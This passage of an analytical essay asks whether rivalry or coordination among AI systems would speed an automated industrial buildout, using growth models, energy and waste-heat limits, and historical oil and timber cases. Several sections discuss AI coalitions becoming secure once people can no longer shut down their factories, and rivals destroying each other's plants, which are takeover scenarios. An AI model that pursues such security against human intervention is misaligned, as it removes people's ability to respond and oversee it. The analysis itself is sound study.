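Rivalry can therefore use up natural resources faster while slowing the growth of industry. The two effects conflict in practice, because digging up 53% of a planet's accessible ore in a year would take a huge number of machines. Early in a buildout, ore is plentiful but machines are scarce, so the slower growth of machinery would probably matter more. Binder put mining at only about 1% of output and judged that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. The rush for ore would probably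 matter later, or at a few exceptionally good deposits.

*Voracity and Growth* (Lane and Tornell, 1997) describes a "voracity effect", in which better technology makes growth slower. In its model, powerful groups can all draw on a productive shared sector, and each can also move capital into a less productive private one. Suppose that shared mines return 80% a year and private workshops return 50%. Each of two AI systems takes as much from the mines as it can without making the other prefer its own workshops. Each can take 30%, which leaves the other a return of 50%, so the mines grow by 80 − 60 = 20% a year. If an invention raises the mines' return to 90%, each AI can take 40%, and growth falls to 10%.

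The voracity effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. *Insecure Property Rights and Long-Run Growth under Increasing Returns* (Itaya and Mino, 2007) shows that in a simple version of the model, the effect occurs only if the groups are unusually willing to shift consumption between years, and never with the logarithmic preferences that the fish war assumes. *The voracity effect revisited* (Strulik, 2012) finds that under a mild condition on preferences, the groups have a better equilibrium in which they leave the private sector alone and voracity disappears. The broader result, that rivals who share capital grow more slowly than a single owner, does not require voracity in this strict sense.

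The models disagree about whether more rivals slow growth. In Lindner and Strulik's model, each additional rival slows it. In Lane and Tornell's, the mines grow faster with ten rivals than with two, because each has to take very little to keep the mines attractive to the other nine. With the first set of returns above, they would grow by 47% a year instead of 20%. In *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity*, Claeys and Maravalle found that when groups differ in bargaining power, adding another can either raise or lower growth. The number of rival AI systems is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a shared industry would grow.

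Rival AI systems might not share machines. If each had its own factories and could easily defend them, it would keep the returns on what it built and have good reason to invest. Rivalry would speed extraction most if systems with secure factories competed for ore that was open to whoever arrived first. If the factories were at risk, the chance that rivals would capture the returns would slow building, and ending the rivalry would be more likely to speed extraction up.

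### Rivals outside the coalition

In the fish war, a coalition behaves like a single user because it counts its members' benefits together. If nine of ten AI systems join, there are in effect two users, and the yearly take falls from 53% of the ore to 18%. The outsider takes as much as the nine members combined, about 9% of the ore a year, and would get only 1% if it joined. A partial coalition can therefore slow depletion a great deal, but each member is tempted to leave and let the others conserve.

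Competition for power makes restraint even riskier. Suppose the nine members start with nine times the outsider's industry and reinvest half their output, while the outsider reinvests everything. On Binder's growth figures, the outsider would catch up in about eight years. Well before then, the coalition would have to grow faster or stop the outsider by force.

The proposed slowdown among American AI companies gives China little reason to join, because it is partly meant to preserve an American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei's essay also spoke of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

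A coalition of AI systems would not be secure while people could still shut down its factories or build a competing AI, so the argument for waiting would not fully apply to it. Once people could no longer stop it, the coalition could wait safely, but it would be too late for them to respond. Coordination would give people more time to respond only if the coalition slowed down before it was secure, for example because it feared that rapid construction would provoke them to act.

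## The case that physical limits set the pace

On the third view, physical limits set the pace, and friction would only delay each stage of the industrial buildout by some years. Binder reasoned similarly about the time companies take to adopt a new technology. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Binder called a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty.

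### How researchers estimate the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates in *The Industrial Explosion*. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night would shorten this, and better management by AI might shorten it by a further factor of two to four. Allowing for construction time and the cost of robots, they estimated a doubling time of about a year or less. The method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which usually need more capital for each dollar of output.

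The second estimate compares a robot's earnings with its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock as well as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only the rent on factory space, not the cost of building it. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthened the estimate to between one and two years, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace the costly human mental work in making a robot. They trusted this method less than the first.

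Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Halving the cost of a robot would double the growth rate, and in many industries costs halve after production has doubled one to five times. Davidson and Hadshar suggested that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They calculated that robots could reach such speeds before running short of energy, but this assumes that the cost trend continues while the number of robots grows a billionfold. If factories or power lines became cheaper more slowly than robots, they would limit overall growth.

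Binder's estimate covers the whole supply chain. As a simplified example of the method, suppose an economy contains only robots and solar panels, each robot needs one panel to run, and a robot takes a year to build either a robot or a panel. Adding a working pair takes two robot-years, so the economy can grow by at most 50% a year. Binder did the same calculation for about 400 industries and found the mix that grows fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts machinery at 17% of output in that mix, compared with 1% in the United States today.

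The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds obstacles one at a time, with every plant running around the clock as in a wartime emergency. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Obstacle added | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (robots and computing are free) | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 70% | 1.0 years |
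| Construction takes time | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

Binder's estimate of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output lies between the last two rows. The result does not depend much on the country. With coarser data covering many countries, the doubling time without labour costs is 1.3 years for the United States and 1.8 years for Germany.

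The calculation assumes that AI can already do every job in the supply chain and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. In a reply to readers, Binder added that it assumes an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If AI needed a thousand times more, growth could be considerably slower until computing became cheaper. Binder doubted that chip production would be a bottleneck but had not checked in detail. The tables may not reveal such a bottleneck if they count chip production as part of a larger industry.

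Jobs that AI could not do would also limit growth. Binder calculated that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could support a twentyfold increase in production. That is only a little over four doublings, though Binder expected AI to take over the remaining tasks by then. The person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because input-output tables record what machines can produce, not whether AI will learn to run them.

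Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries. It makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder found that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvested everything they could. The first doubling would take roughly four years and the second about two.

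Better use of known methods could then make growth faster. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Once robots make labour cheap, the older design becomes the better investment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if industry combines methods from different decades and leaves out offices, canteens and other things that only human workers need.

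### Construction time

A factory ties up steel and machinery for months before it produces anything. Binder described the effect with a simple equation. If each unit of capital produces A units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = A · e^(−gτ)

The exponential term appears because the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. With A = 0.8, a six-month delay cuts growth from 80% to 59% a year and raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14. With the same delay, better machines that raised A tenfold would make growth only about four times as fast.

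Construction delays reduce what a fast-growing economy would gain from coordination. Suppose conflict uses up half of all output, which halves A, and nothing wears out. Without a construction delay, growth would also halve. With a six-month delay and A starting at 8, growth falls only from 240% to 170% a year, and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to 4.9. The lost output matters less because construction time was already slowing growth.

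Mistrust could also lengthen the delay τ, for example if rivals searched every shipment for sabotage or would not start a power station until they had settled who owned it. A month's delay means much more lost growth for an economy that doubles every four months than for one that doubles every two years. Coordination would then speed up the buildout mainly by shortening these delays, an effect that AI systems' weapons spending alone would not capture.

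Large projects take years today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years for Hyperion, a data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts that Meta is building, and about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thought robot crews working around the clock could build most factories in three to six months. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay would be about half that. Some steps would be hard to speed up, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to bring defects down to an acceptable level.

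### Energy, ore and fuel

A solar panel adds nothing to the energy supply until it has produced as much energy as its manufacture used. If this takes a year, a solar-powered economy can't double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limits its growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a US power industry rebuilt from today's solar panels would need 1.6 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, including the energy used by suppliers. Steel mills, by contrast, would need less than three weeks to produce enough steel to replace themselves. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power would lengthen the shortest possible doubling time for the whole economy from about 7 months to 17.

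Solar panels could generate the energy used to make them much sooner than they do now. Today's panels last about 25 years, but a long life is of little use in an economy that doubles every few months, because an old panel would supply a negligible share of the power. Binder designed a panel that lasts one year, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The full system, including batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories and the time needed to build them, the system could double in a little over two weeks.

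The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Other bottlenecks would remain even if energy were cheap. With today's methods, free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate only from 115% to about 150% a year. Binder thought robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up than panels, because their supply chains are longer.

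Ore is a weaker limit in the early stages. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining roughly as much again. Miners would have to dig poorer ore, and below a grade of about 0.1% the copper is dispersed in ordinary rock, where extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy with ten times today's capital would come close to that grade, but it could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. Binder calculated that poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about two percentage points over the first several doublings.

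Fuel would run short sooner. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, and a nuclear-powered one in about 17. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, which would make the solar estimate too optimistic. They also said that factories can already turn coal and gas into oil.

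Land area sets a more distant limit. Covering all land with Binder's panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), roughly 300 times the energy people use today. It would also take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, about as much as geologists expect all deposits to hold, including undiscovered ones. A growing industry would reach this point after about eight doublings, and would then need the oceans, nuclear power or sunlight collected in space.

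### Waste heat

People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If power use rose tenfold each century, as Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* projects from current trends, then after 400 years it would exceed the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. An economy whose power use doubled every year would reach that level in about 13 years.

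Much smaller amounts of heat would change the climate. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 235 watts per square metre of its surface. An industry that released 1% as much heat would produce 1,200 terawatts, 60 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level after about 6 doublings, and 10% after about 9.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight adds 2.4 watts per square metre, so at the same ratio it would cause a little under 2 °C of warming. Waste heat equal to 10% would cause about 18 °C, though that figure is very rough because the climate may respond differently to such a large change. Without feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, the warming would be about 0.7 °C at 1% and 7 °C at 10%.

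The full warming would take decades or longer because the oceans heat up slowly, but the first effects would come quickly. At 10%, the heat released in one year would warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by more than 3 °C if none of it escaped.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that limits like these rule out explosive growth, partly because more efficient machines lead people to use more of them. The figures above do not support so strong a conclusion. Waste heat would make the Earth very hard to live on after about nine doublings, but it would hardly slow the first five, which would make the economy 32 times its present size. AI systems might also tolerate temperatures that people could not.

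Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. If 100 units of sunlight fall on a panel, it might absorb 90 and turn 25 of them into electricity. All 90 eventually become heat. Dark ground would have absorbed 85, so the panel adds only 5. Pale desert sand might have absorbed 60, in which case the panel adds 30. A nuclear plant supplying the same electricity would add about 75, since it loses roughly two units of heat for each unit of electricity. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down would also be extra heat. An industry that relied on panels in dark places could therefore grow several times larger for the same warming, as long as it had enough land and sea for the panels.

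### How many years friction would buy

The table shows the dates that follow if industry doubles every year without friction and every two years with it. Slowing growth that much would require very destructive conflict. The last two rows apply if automated industry starts from a thousandth of today's energy use and has to grow on its own, which adds ten doublings.

| Growth in energy use | Doublings | Without friction | With friction | Years gained |
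|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 6 | 6 years | 12 years | 6 |
| 20 terawatts to 10% | 9 | 9 years | 18 years | 9 |
| 0.02 terawatts to 1% | 16 | 16 years | 32 years | 16 |
| 0.02 terawatts to 10% | 19 | 19 years | 38 years | 19 |

A small start would probably cause less delay than the last two rows suggest, because the existing economy could supply automated industry with machines and materials. In a simple version of Binder's calculation, total output doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP goes into automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% does.

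The gain also shrinks if technology keeps improving. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of industry, the pace *The Industrial Explosion* gives for the economy as a whole. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each, for a total of 5¼ years. Friction that made every doubling take twice as long would add another 5¼ years, rather than the nine it would add if every doubling took a year. Even over nineteen doublings, it would add just under six years.

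Friction would cause even less delay if technology improved with time instead of with production, for instance because AI systems continued their research while their factories stood idle. If the growth rate possible without friction doubled every two years, nine doublings would take 4.1 years without friction and 5.7 years with friction that halved growth. Such friction could never cause a delay of more than two years, because better technology would double the growth rate in that time and offset the halving.

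### Why a few years could still matter

The time gained is short compared with the history of the planet, but long for human institutions. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to address it in 1987, which was quick for a global treaty. In two years, an industry that doubled every year would grow fourfold, while one that doubled every two years would only double. Slower growth would give governments more time to react and a smaller industry to deal with when they did.

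Timing may also affect who ends up in control. Binder noted that if production doubles every year, a side that starts two years early has four times the production of the other. The physical limits would be the same whoever won, but the outcome for people could be very different.

Friction may also matter most at the start, when plants are few and easy to destroy. If automated industry consisted of two robot factories, destroying one would set it back by a full doubling, which takes a year at the initial pace. With a thousand factories, losing one would set it back by about half a day. The early setback would be smaller if the rest of the economy could quickly supply a replacement, but machine tools would be scarce in those years because everyone would want them to build robots.

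Improving technology strengthens this point. In the example where nine doublings take 5¼ years, the first three take three years. If friction doubled the length of only those three and then disappeared, it would still add three years, more than half the delay it would cause if it lasted throughout. The third view is therefore more convincing about the later stages, when industry is large and construction time, land and heat restrict everyone, than about the first few doublings, when industry is still small enough for people to stop.

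## What human resource extraction shows about mistrust

The amount by which mistrust would slow the first few doublings depends on whether owners who fear losing their property dig faster or stop building mines. Economists have compared the use of oil and timber under governments that honour contracts and governments that seize property.

### Forests and oil under insecure governments

Ownership risk is the chance that an owner loses an asset, or its future returns, to someone else. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, estimated its effects across countries, counting theft, surprise taxes and arbitrary court rulings as well as outright seizure. If r is the interest rate and π is the chance of loss each year, an owner should multiply income due next year by

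(1 − π) / (1 + r)

If the interest rate r is 5% and there is no risk of loss, $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today. A 10% risk of loss each year reduces that to $21, the same as if there were no risk and the interest rate were about 17%.

This discounting can make people cut forests sooner but leave oil in the ground. Suppose the trees in a forest gain 8% in value each year. A secure owner who could earn 5% elsewhere leaves them standing. An owner who faces the 10% risk cuts them now, which takes little more than labour. Now suppose that opening an oilfield costs $100 million and brings in $15 million every year afterwards. That income is worth $300 million to a secure owner but only $90 million to an insecure one, so the insecure owner doesn't open the field.

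Bohn and Deacon could not observe π directly, so they inferred it from politics. Using 3,225 yearly observations of countries, they estimated how well a country's type of government and its record of revolutions, assassinations, guerrilla warfare and similar events predicted the share of output it invested, after allowing for income, schooling and openness to trade. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their output than monarchies, a large gap when the average was 16%. Each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution lowered investment by 0.14 points. Bohn and Deacon added up these political effects to give each country a score for ownership security, then compared that score with the country's use of forests and oil. The table shows how forest and oil use differed when the score was one standard deviation lower, which is roughly the gap between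 a typical country and a fairly insecure one.

| Outcome | Data | Difference in the less secure country |
|---|---|---|
| Forest area | 71 countries, 1980–85 | 2.3 percentage points worse over five years |
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 yearly observations | About 46% fewer |
| Share of known oil reserves pumped per year | 687 yearly observations | About 25% lower |

The drilling result is the least surprising of the three, because the score reflects political conditions that go with low investment, and drilling is itself an investment. Pumping is a better test because, in theory, ownership risk could either raise or lower it. An owner who already has pumps should run them faster when a seizure looks likely, but should also buy fewer pumps over the following years. Comparisons between countries mostly capture the long run, and in those comparisons the shortage of equipment outweighed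 the incentive to pump faster.

The rush to pump did appear in a few places. When Bohn and Deacon examined each of 25 countries separately over time, security had a clear effect in only seven. Pumping slowed as risk rose in four of these, but sped up in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low and changed often. Across all countries, pumping was also faster where assassinations and guerrilla warfare were common. Bohn and Deacon suggested that such events signal a threat to the oil reserves, while an undemocratic government signals a threat to the equipment.

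Both the forest and oil results are open to doubt. The oil result disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time, because political security changes little within a country. Some other lasting difference between countries might therefore explain the result. When Bohn and Deacon used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases, the forest effect halved and could have been due to chance. In the journal version, Bohn and Deacon (2000) concluded only that ownership risk slows resource use "in some circumstances".

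### When Western powers stopped protecting oil companies

The effect of ownership risk is easier to separate from lasting differences between countries when the risk changes suddenly. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, found such a change in the late 1960s. Until then, the United States, Britain and France had used military force, or the threat of it, to make foreign governments honour contracts with their oil companies. In 1953, for example, the American and British intelligence services backed a coup in Iran after its prime minister nationalised the oil industry. Around 1967, military interventions by the three powers fell from about 2.4 a year to about one. Seizures of foreign companies' property, across all industries, then rose from around 15 a year to 40.

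Paltseva and colleagues collected data on 7,450 oil and gas fields that 144 multinational companies had operated. For each field, they measured how many years it took to produce 66% of the output from its first 35 years. On average, this took about 14 years in countries with strong institutions and 16 in countries with weak ones.

The study uses a triple-difference design to isolate the effect of losing military protection. It combines comparisons between fields that started before and after the change, between countries with weak and strong institutions, and between American, British and French companies and other multinationals. For companies from the three powers, the extra delay in weak countries grew by about four years after 1970. For the other companies it grew by about half a year, which could easily be chance. A fuller calculation, which allows for conditions specific to each company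 and country in each period, puts the effect of lost protection at two years, with a margin of error from about five months to three and a half years. It covers the 2,677 fields that started between 1960 and 1980.

The design rules out many other explanations. For instance, the 1973 oil price shock affected all companies in a country, so it could explain the result only if it affected American, British and French companies differently from the rest. The timing also fits, since the delays jumped in 1971, just after a sharp rise in seizures.

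Paltseva and colleagues interpret the delay as a way of doing business without enforcement. Suppose a government values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, and expects that the taxes it will collect from next year on will be worth $50 million next year. Seizing the company's profits would end the relationship and forfeit those taxes, so it is worthwhile only if this year's profits exceed $40 million. The company can protect itself by keeping the operation small at first and promising higher taxes later. If courts or foreign troops would defeat four out of five attempts at seizure, the company could safely have up to $200 million in profits within the government's reach and build faster.

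The other multinationals, which had no great power to protect them, were already starting slowly before 1967. Governments in weak countries also gained from the change. Their share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points relative to that of governments in strong countries, which made up for the average of more than $1 billion a year that each lost through delay.

After the United States later stationed troops in Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, with those governments' consent, new fields there reached the 66% mark sooner and the governments' share of profits fell. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the theory predicts both changes when enforcement improves.

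The two-year estimate probably understates the slowdown, because it covers only fields that companies developed. After 1967, countries with weak institutions awarded fewer new licences than those with strong ones. But some of the missing projects moved to countries with stronger institutions. Paltseva and colleagues cite James Cust and Torfinn Harding, who found that exploratory drilling near a border tends to be on the side with stronger institutions. World extraction therefore fell by less than a comparison of countries suggests.

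### Too many owners above the shale

Extraction can also stall even where ownership is secure. The Bakken, a large formation of oil-bearing shale in North Dakota, lies partly under the Fort Berthold Indian reservation. A shale well goes down and then runs sideways for about two miles, draining around 1,280 acres, so a driller usually needs leases from many landowners. Leonard and Parker (2018), in *Private vs. Government Ownership of Natural Resources*, studied more than 12,000 parcels there during the fracking boom of 2005–15.

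The reservation is a good place for a test because its ownership pattern was set before anyone knew that the shale below would become valuable. The US government divided much of the land into farms between 1887 and 1934, and a water project in 1951 brought some parcels under tribal government ownership. This left three kinds of land: ordinary private parcels, parcels that the first owner's heirs hold jointly (about fifteen people on average), and land that belongs to the tribal government.

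Leonard and Parker compared each kind with a continuous block of tribal government land. One large private parcel would yield about 301 more barrels an acre, but each additional private parcel in the surrounding 1,550 acres lowers the yield by 0.893 barrels. With n private parcels, the advantage of private ownership is therefore

300.6 − 0.893n

The advantage reaches zero at about 336 parcels, when each parcel is just under 5 acres. For jointly owned land, the advantage starts at only 141.5 barrels and shrinks by 5.78 barrels with each extra parcel, so it disappears at about 24 parcels, or 63 acres each. More than half of the jointly owned parcels were smaller than 63 acres.

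Mixing tribal government and private parcels was the worst arrangement. A single tribal government parcel among private ones cut expected production by 42%, because the driller had to go through the government's approval process and still bargain with all the private owners. Drillers also paid higher royalty rates where there were more parcels, as one would expect from the railway example of separate toll collectors.

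*Three Essays on the Structure of Property Rights to Natural Resources* (Leonard, 2016) found that subdivision delayed drilling, and therefore payments to landowners. The published study, *Fragmented Ownership and Natural Resource Use* (Leonard and Parker, 2021), confirmed that all three forms of divided ownership reduced production. According to a Hoover Institution summary, the divided ownership cost the reservation's residents at least $110 million in earnings.

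Each of these landowners could refuse or hold out for more, and courts upheld that right. This was the obstacle, not fear that someone would seize their oil. AI systems that could take land by force might not face this obstacle, though they would then face losses from conflict.

### Rival wells on a shared oilfield

In older American oilfields, divided ownership had the opposite effect. Oil in an ordinary reservoir flows towards whichever well lowers the pressure, so landowners can drain a neighbour's oil from their own land. Under the legal rule of capture, that oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Shale oil stays trapped until someone fractures the rock, so neighbours on the Bakken could block each other but could not drain each other's oil.

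*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes five large oil fields in Oklahoma and Texas after 1926. On the Hendrick field, companies drilled a $57,000 well for every 10 acres, though one for every 80 acres would have drained the field quickly. Rapid pumping also wasted the underground pressure that drives oil to the surface. A federal board estimated at the time that competitive pumping recovered 20–25% of the oil, compared with 85–90% under controlled withdrawal.

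The companies knew this and tried to agree on limits. Their success depended heavily on how few of them there were. The table shows this as the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration of ownership. Yates had six companies, but one owned 71% of the wells, so Yates counts as 1.9.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal companies | Private agreement | What it took to limit output |
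|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | After two months | The companies' own agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | After one month | An agreement at first, later the state |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | State enforcement |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | State enforcement |
| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Soldiers, and later federal controls |

At Yates, the companies held production below 150,000 barrels a day, although the wells might briefly have produced 4 million. In East Texas, more than a thousand companies had drilled 10,000 wells by early 1933, and production passed a million barrels a day that May. The governor of Texas closed the field twice under martial law. Official quotas gave each well a fixed allowance, so companies drilled more wells to get more allowances. A congressional committee later put the number of unnecessary wells at 23,000.

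Coordination therefore slowed extraction from these fields but prolonged it. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of ten fields from before regulation with ten from after it. Fifteen years after discovery, the earlier fields were producing 8.6% of their peak output and the later fields 73.9%. An agreement that slows extraction in its first years can thus increase the total amount extracted.

This case also shows that mistrust does not always slow projects that need a lot of capital. Oil wells in Texas were expensive, yet rivals drilled far too many of them. Companies could risk the money because American courts protected their rigs and the oil they had already brought up. Only the oil underground was open to rivals, and the quickest way to secure it was to drill more wells.

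### Why companies failed to unify the fields

The most complete solution was to unify an oil field, with one company running it and the others receiving fixed shares of the income. This resembles the close forms of coordination that AI systems might adopt, because it removes the reason to race. The trade press estimated that unifying early would recover two to five times as much oil from fields that lose pressure easily. Yet by 1947, companies had fully unified only 12 of about 3,000 American fields.

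Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, traced most of the failures to disagreement about what each company's land was worth. Shares had to be permanent, because once one operator rearranged the wells, nobody could tell whose land a barrel came from. Each company had its own drilling records, which others could not fully check, and its own engineers to interpret them. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

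Partial agreements created new costs. Companies split the Slaughter field in Texas into 28 separately run areas, then spent over $150 million on 427 wells along the boundaries. These wells produced no oil. Their only purpose was to inject water that kept oil from moving into neighbours' areas, which makes them a close human example of friction.

The rules for reaching agreement made a large difference. On federal land, which covers much of Wyoming, the government encouraged companies to unify before they explored, when nobody knew who had the best land. Oklahoma allowed unification only after development but could force everyone to join once the owners of 63% of the land agreed, while Texas required every owner to agree.

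| Share of oil from fully unified fields | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | 0% | 20% |

The states also differed in the age and size of their fields, but Libecap and Wiggins still found large gaps between them after accounting for these differences. Better laws were hard to pass in Texas because the small companies that gained from draining oil from their neighbours' land opposed them.

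AI systems might avoid some of this trouble if they could inspect each other's sensors as well as code, because they could then settle how porous a rock is much faster than rival engineers did. But an ability to keep promises would not have been enough on its own, since the oil companies had courts to enforce their contracts and still could not agree on shares. The Wyoming result suggests that AI systems would find it easiest to divide up deposits before surveying them, because they would have more to argue about once each knew what its own territory contained.

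### An oil cartel and a world war

OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, is the best-known case of coordination that restricts extraction. Its members tried to limit output between 1974 and 1985. By Bohn and Deacon's estimates, Saudi Arabia and Iran then pumped about 55% less of their reserves each year than prices, political security and the type of oil would predict, and Iraq about 60% less. Algeria and Indonesia showed no clear difference from the predicted rate, and Ecuador pumped almost 50% more.

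Coordination probably explains only part of these gaps. Iran had a revolution in 1979, and its war with Iraq began the next year. Bohn and Deacon's model also fitted the data better when it treated OPEC members as different in every year, not just during the period of output limits.

OPEC's motive for limiting extraction may not apply to AI systems either. OPEC holds back oil to raise the price its customers pay. A coalition of AI systems that used all its metal in its own factories would have no customers, so it would need another reason to hold back, such as saving ore for later or avoiding a dangerous mistake.

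The Second World War is the clearest case of conflict raising output. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled each year on average. Some of this growth came from using workers and plants that the Depression had left idle, and some came from cutting civilian production. Early in 1942, for example, the government banned the production of new cars for private buyers. The war sped up the extraction of some materials but not all of them. In October 1942 the government closed most gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to copper and other metals the war needed.

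The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that mobilization lowered productivity in American manufacturing. Output rose, but factories produced less from a given quantity of labour and capital. They had to switch suddenly to goods they had never made in large numbers. Shortages interrupted production, and companies hoarded scarce materials, which made the shortages worse. Japan's conquests in Asia cut off most of the natural rubber supply, and German submarines sank oil tankers off the American coast. Workers became much faster at making bombers and ships, but Field thought most of this skill had little use after the war.

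Field's argument matters for a buildout because growth depends on making machines that can make more machines, which bombers cannot do. Rivalry between AI systems could produce a similar surge if they had been using much of their output for other purposes and diverted it to industry. It would have less effect on systems that were already reinvesting everything. Central agencies also did a great deal of coordination within each country during the war, allocating steel, copper and labour. Cooperation within states rose along with conflict between them, so the surge is not evidence of the effect of rivalry alone.

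### How far the pattern extends to AI systems

The oil cases differ mostly because owners stood to lose different things. Texas drillers could lose the oil underground but not their rigs, so they rushed. Companies in insecure countries could lose their rigs and pipelines, so they built fewer or started small. The Bakken differed because too many people could refuse to allow drilling. Fear of losing equipment matters more when a project needs more capital, so it matters very little in clearing a forest and a great deal in opening an oilfield.

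Machines would at first be scarcer than ore, so an early AI buildout would probably resemble oil production in an insecure country more than East Texas, and mistrust would slow it. A rush like the one in East Texas is more likely later, if factories are secure by then.

A government that takes over an oilfield can usually hire people to run it, but an AI might build factories that stop working, or destroy themselves, when a rival captures them. The rival would then gain little by seizing them, though it might still want to destroy them.

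Sharing a deposit would not always cause a rush to extract it either. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* describes a model in which some of the firms that share a stock will lose access to it, but nobody knows which. All of them may then extract less today, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. One reason to save some of the stock is that the firms that keep access will have fewer rivals to share it with. AI systems that expected a war to eliminate some of them might reason the same way.

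The human evidence also allows a rough estimate of how much mistrust could slow growth. In Bohn and Deacon's data, a drop in security of one standard deviation went with a fall in investment of 4.3% of national output, about a quarter of the average investment rate. If mistrust made AI systems invest a quarter less, the growth formula with A = 0.8 and d = 0.1 would give 0.8 × 0.74 − 0.1, or about 49% a year, and output would double in about 17 months instead of 12. That delay is noticeable, but much smaller than the one the contest models predict for two rivals that put half of their output into arms.

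The true figure could be lower, because an oil company that distrusts one government can invest in a safer country, which exaggerates the effect of mistrust in comparisons between countries. AI systems that mistrusted each other everywhere would have no safer place to go and might build anyway.

It could also be much higher. Even the least secure companies in these studies usually dealt with governments that wanted the oil industry to keep running, and rival drillers in Texas did not attack each other's wells. Oilfields are a reasonable guide to AI systems that steal, tax or bargain, but the calculations of arming and war damage are more relevant to systems that destroy each other's factories.

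## What present AI systems do when they work together

Oil companies had courts to enforce their contracts and still took years to agree on how to share a field. AI systems might reach agreement more easily. Researchers have begun to test this with groups of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. The tests involve mathematics, programming and office work. The longest took a few weeks, and a failed run cost little. None involved machinery that takes a year to build and that a rival could seize, so the results are better evidence of how AI systems divide work and settle disputes than of how fast they would mine.

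### Large joint projects

The largest joint projects so far are formalisations, in which agents rewrite a mathematical proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, and one researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that listed which statements still needed proof.

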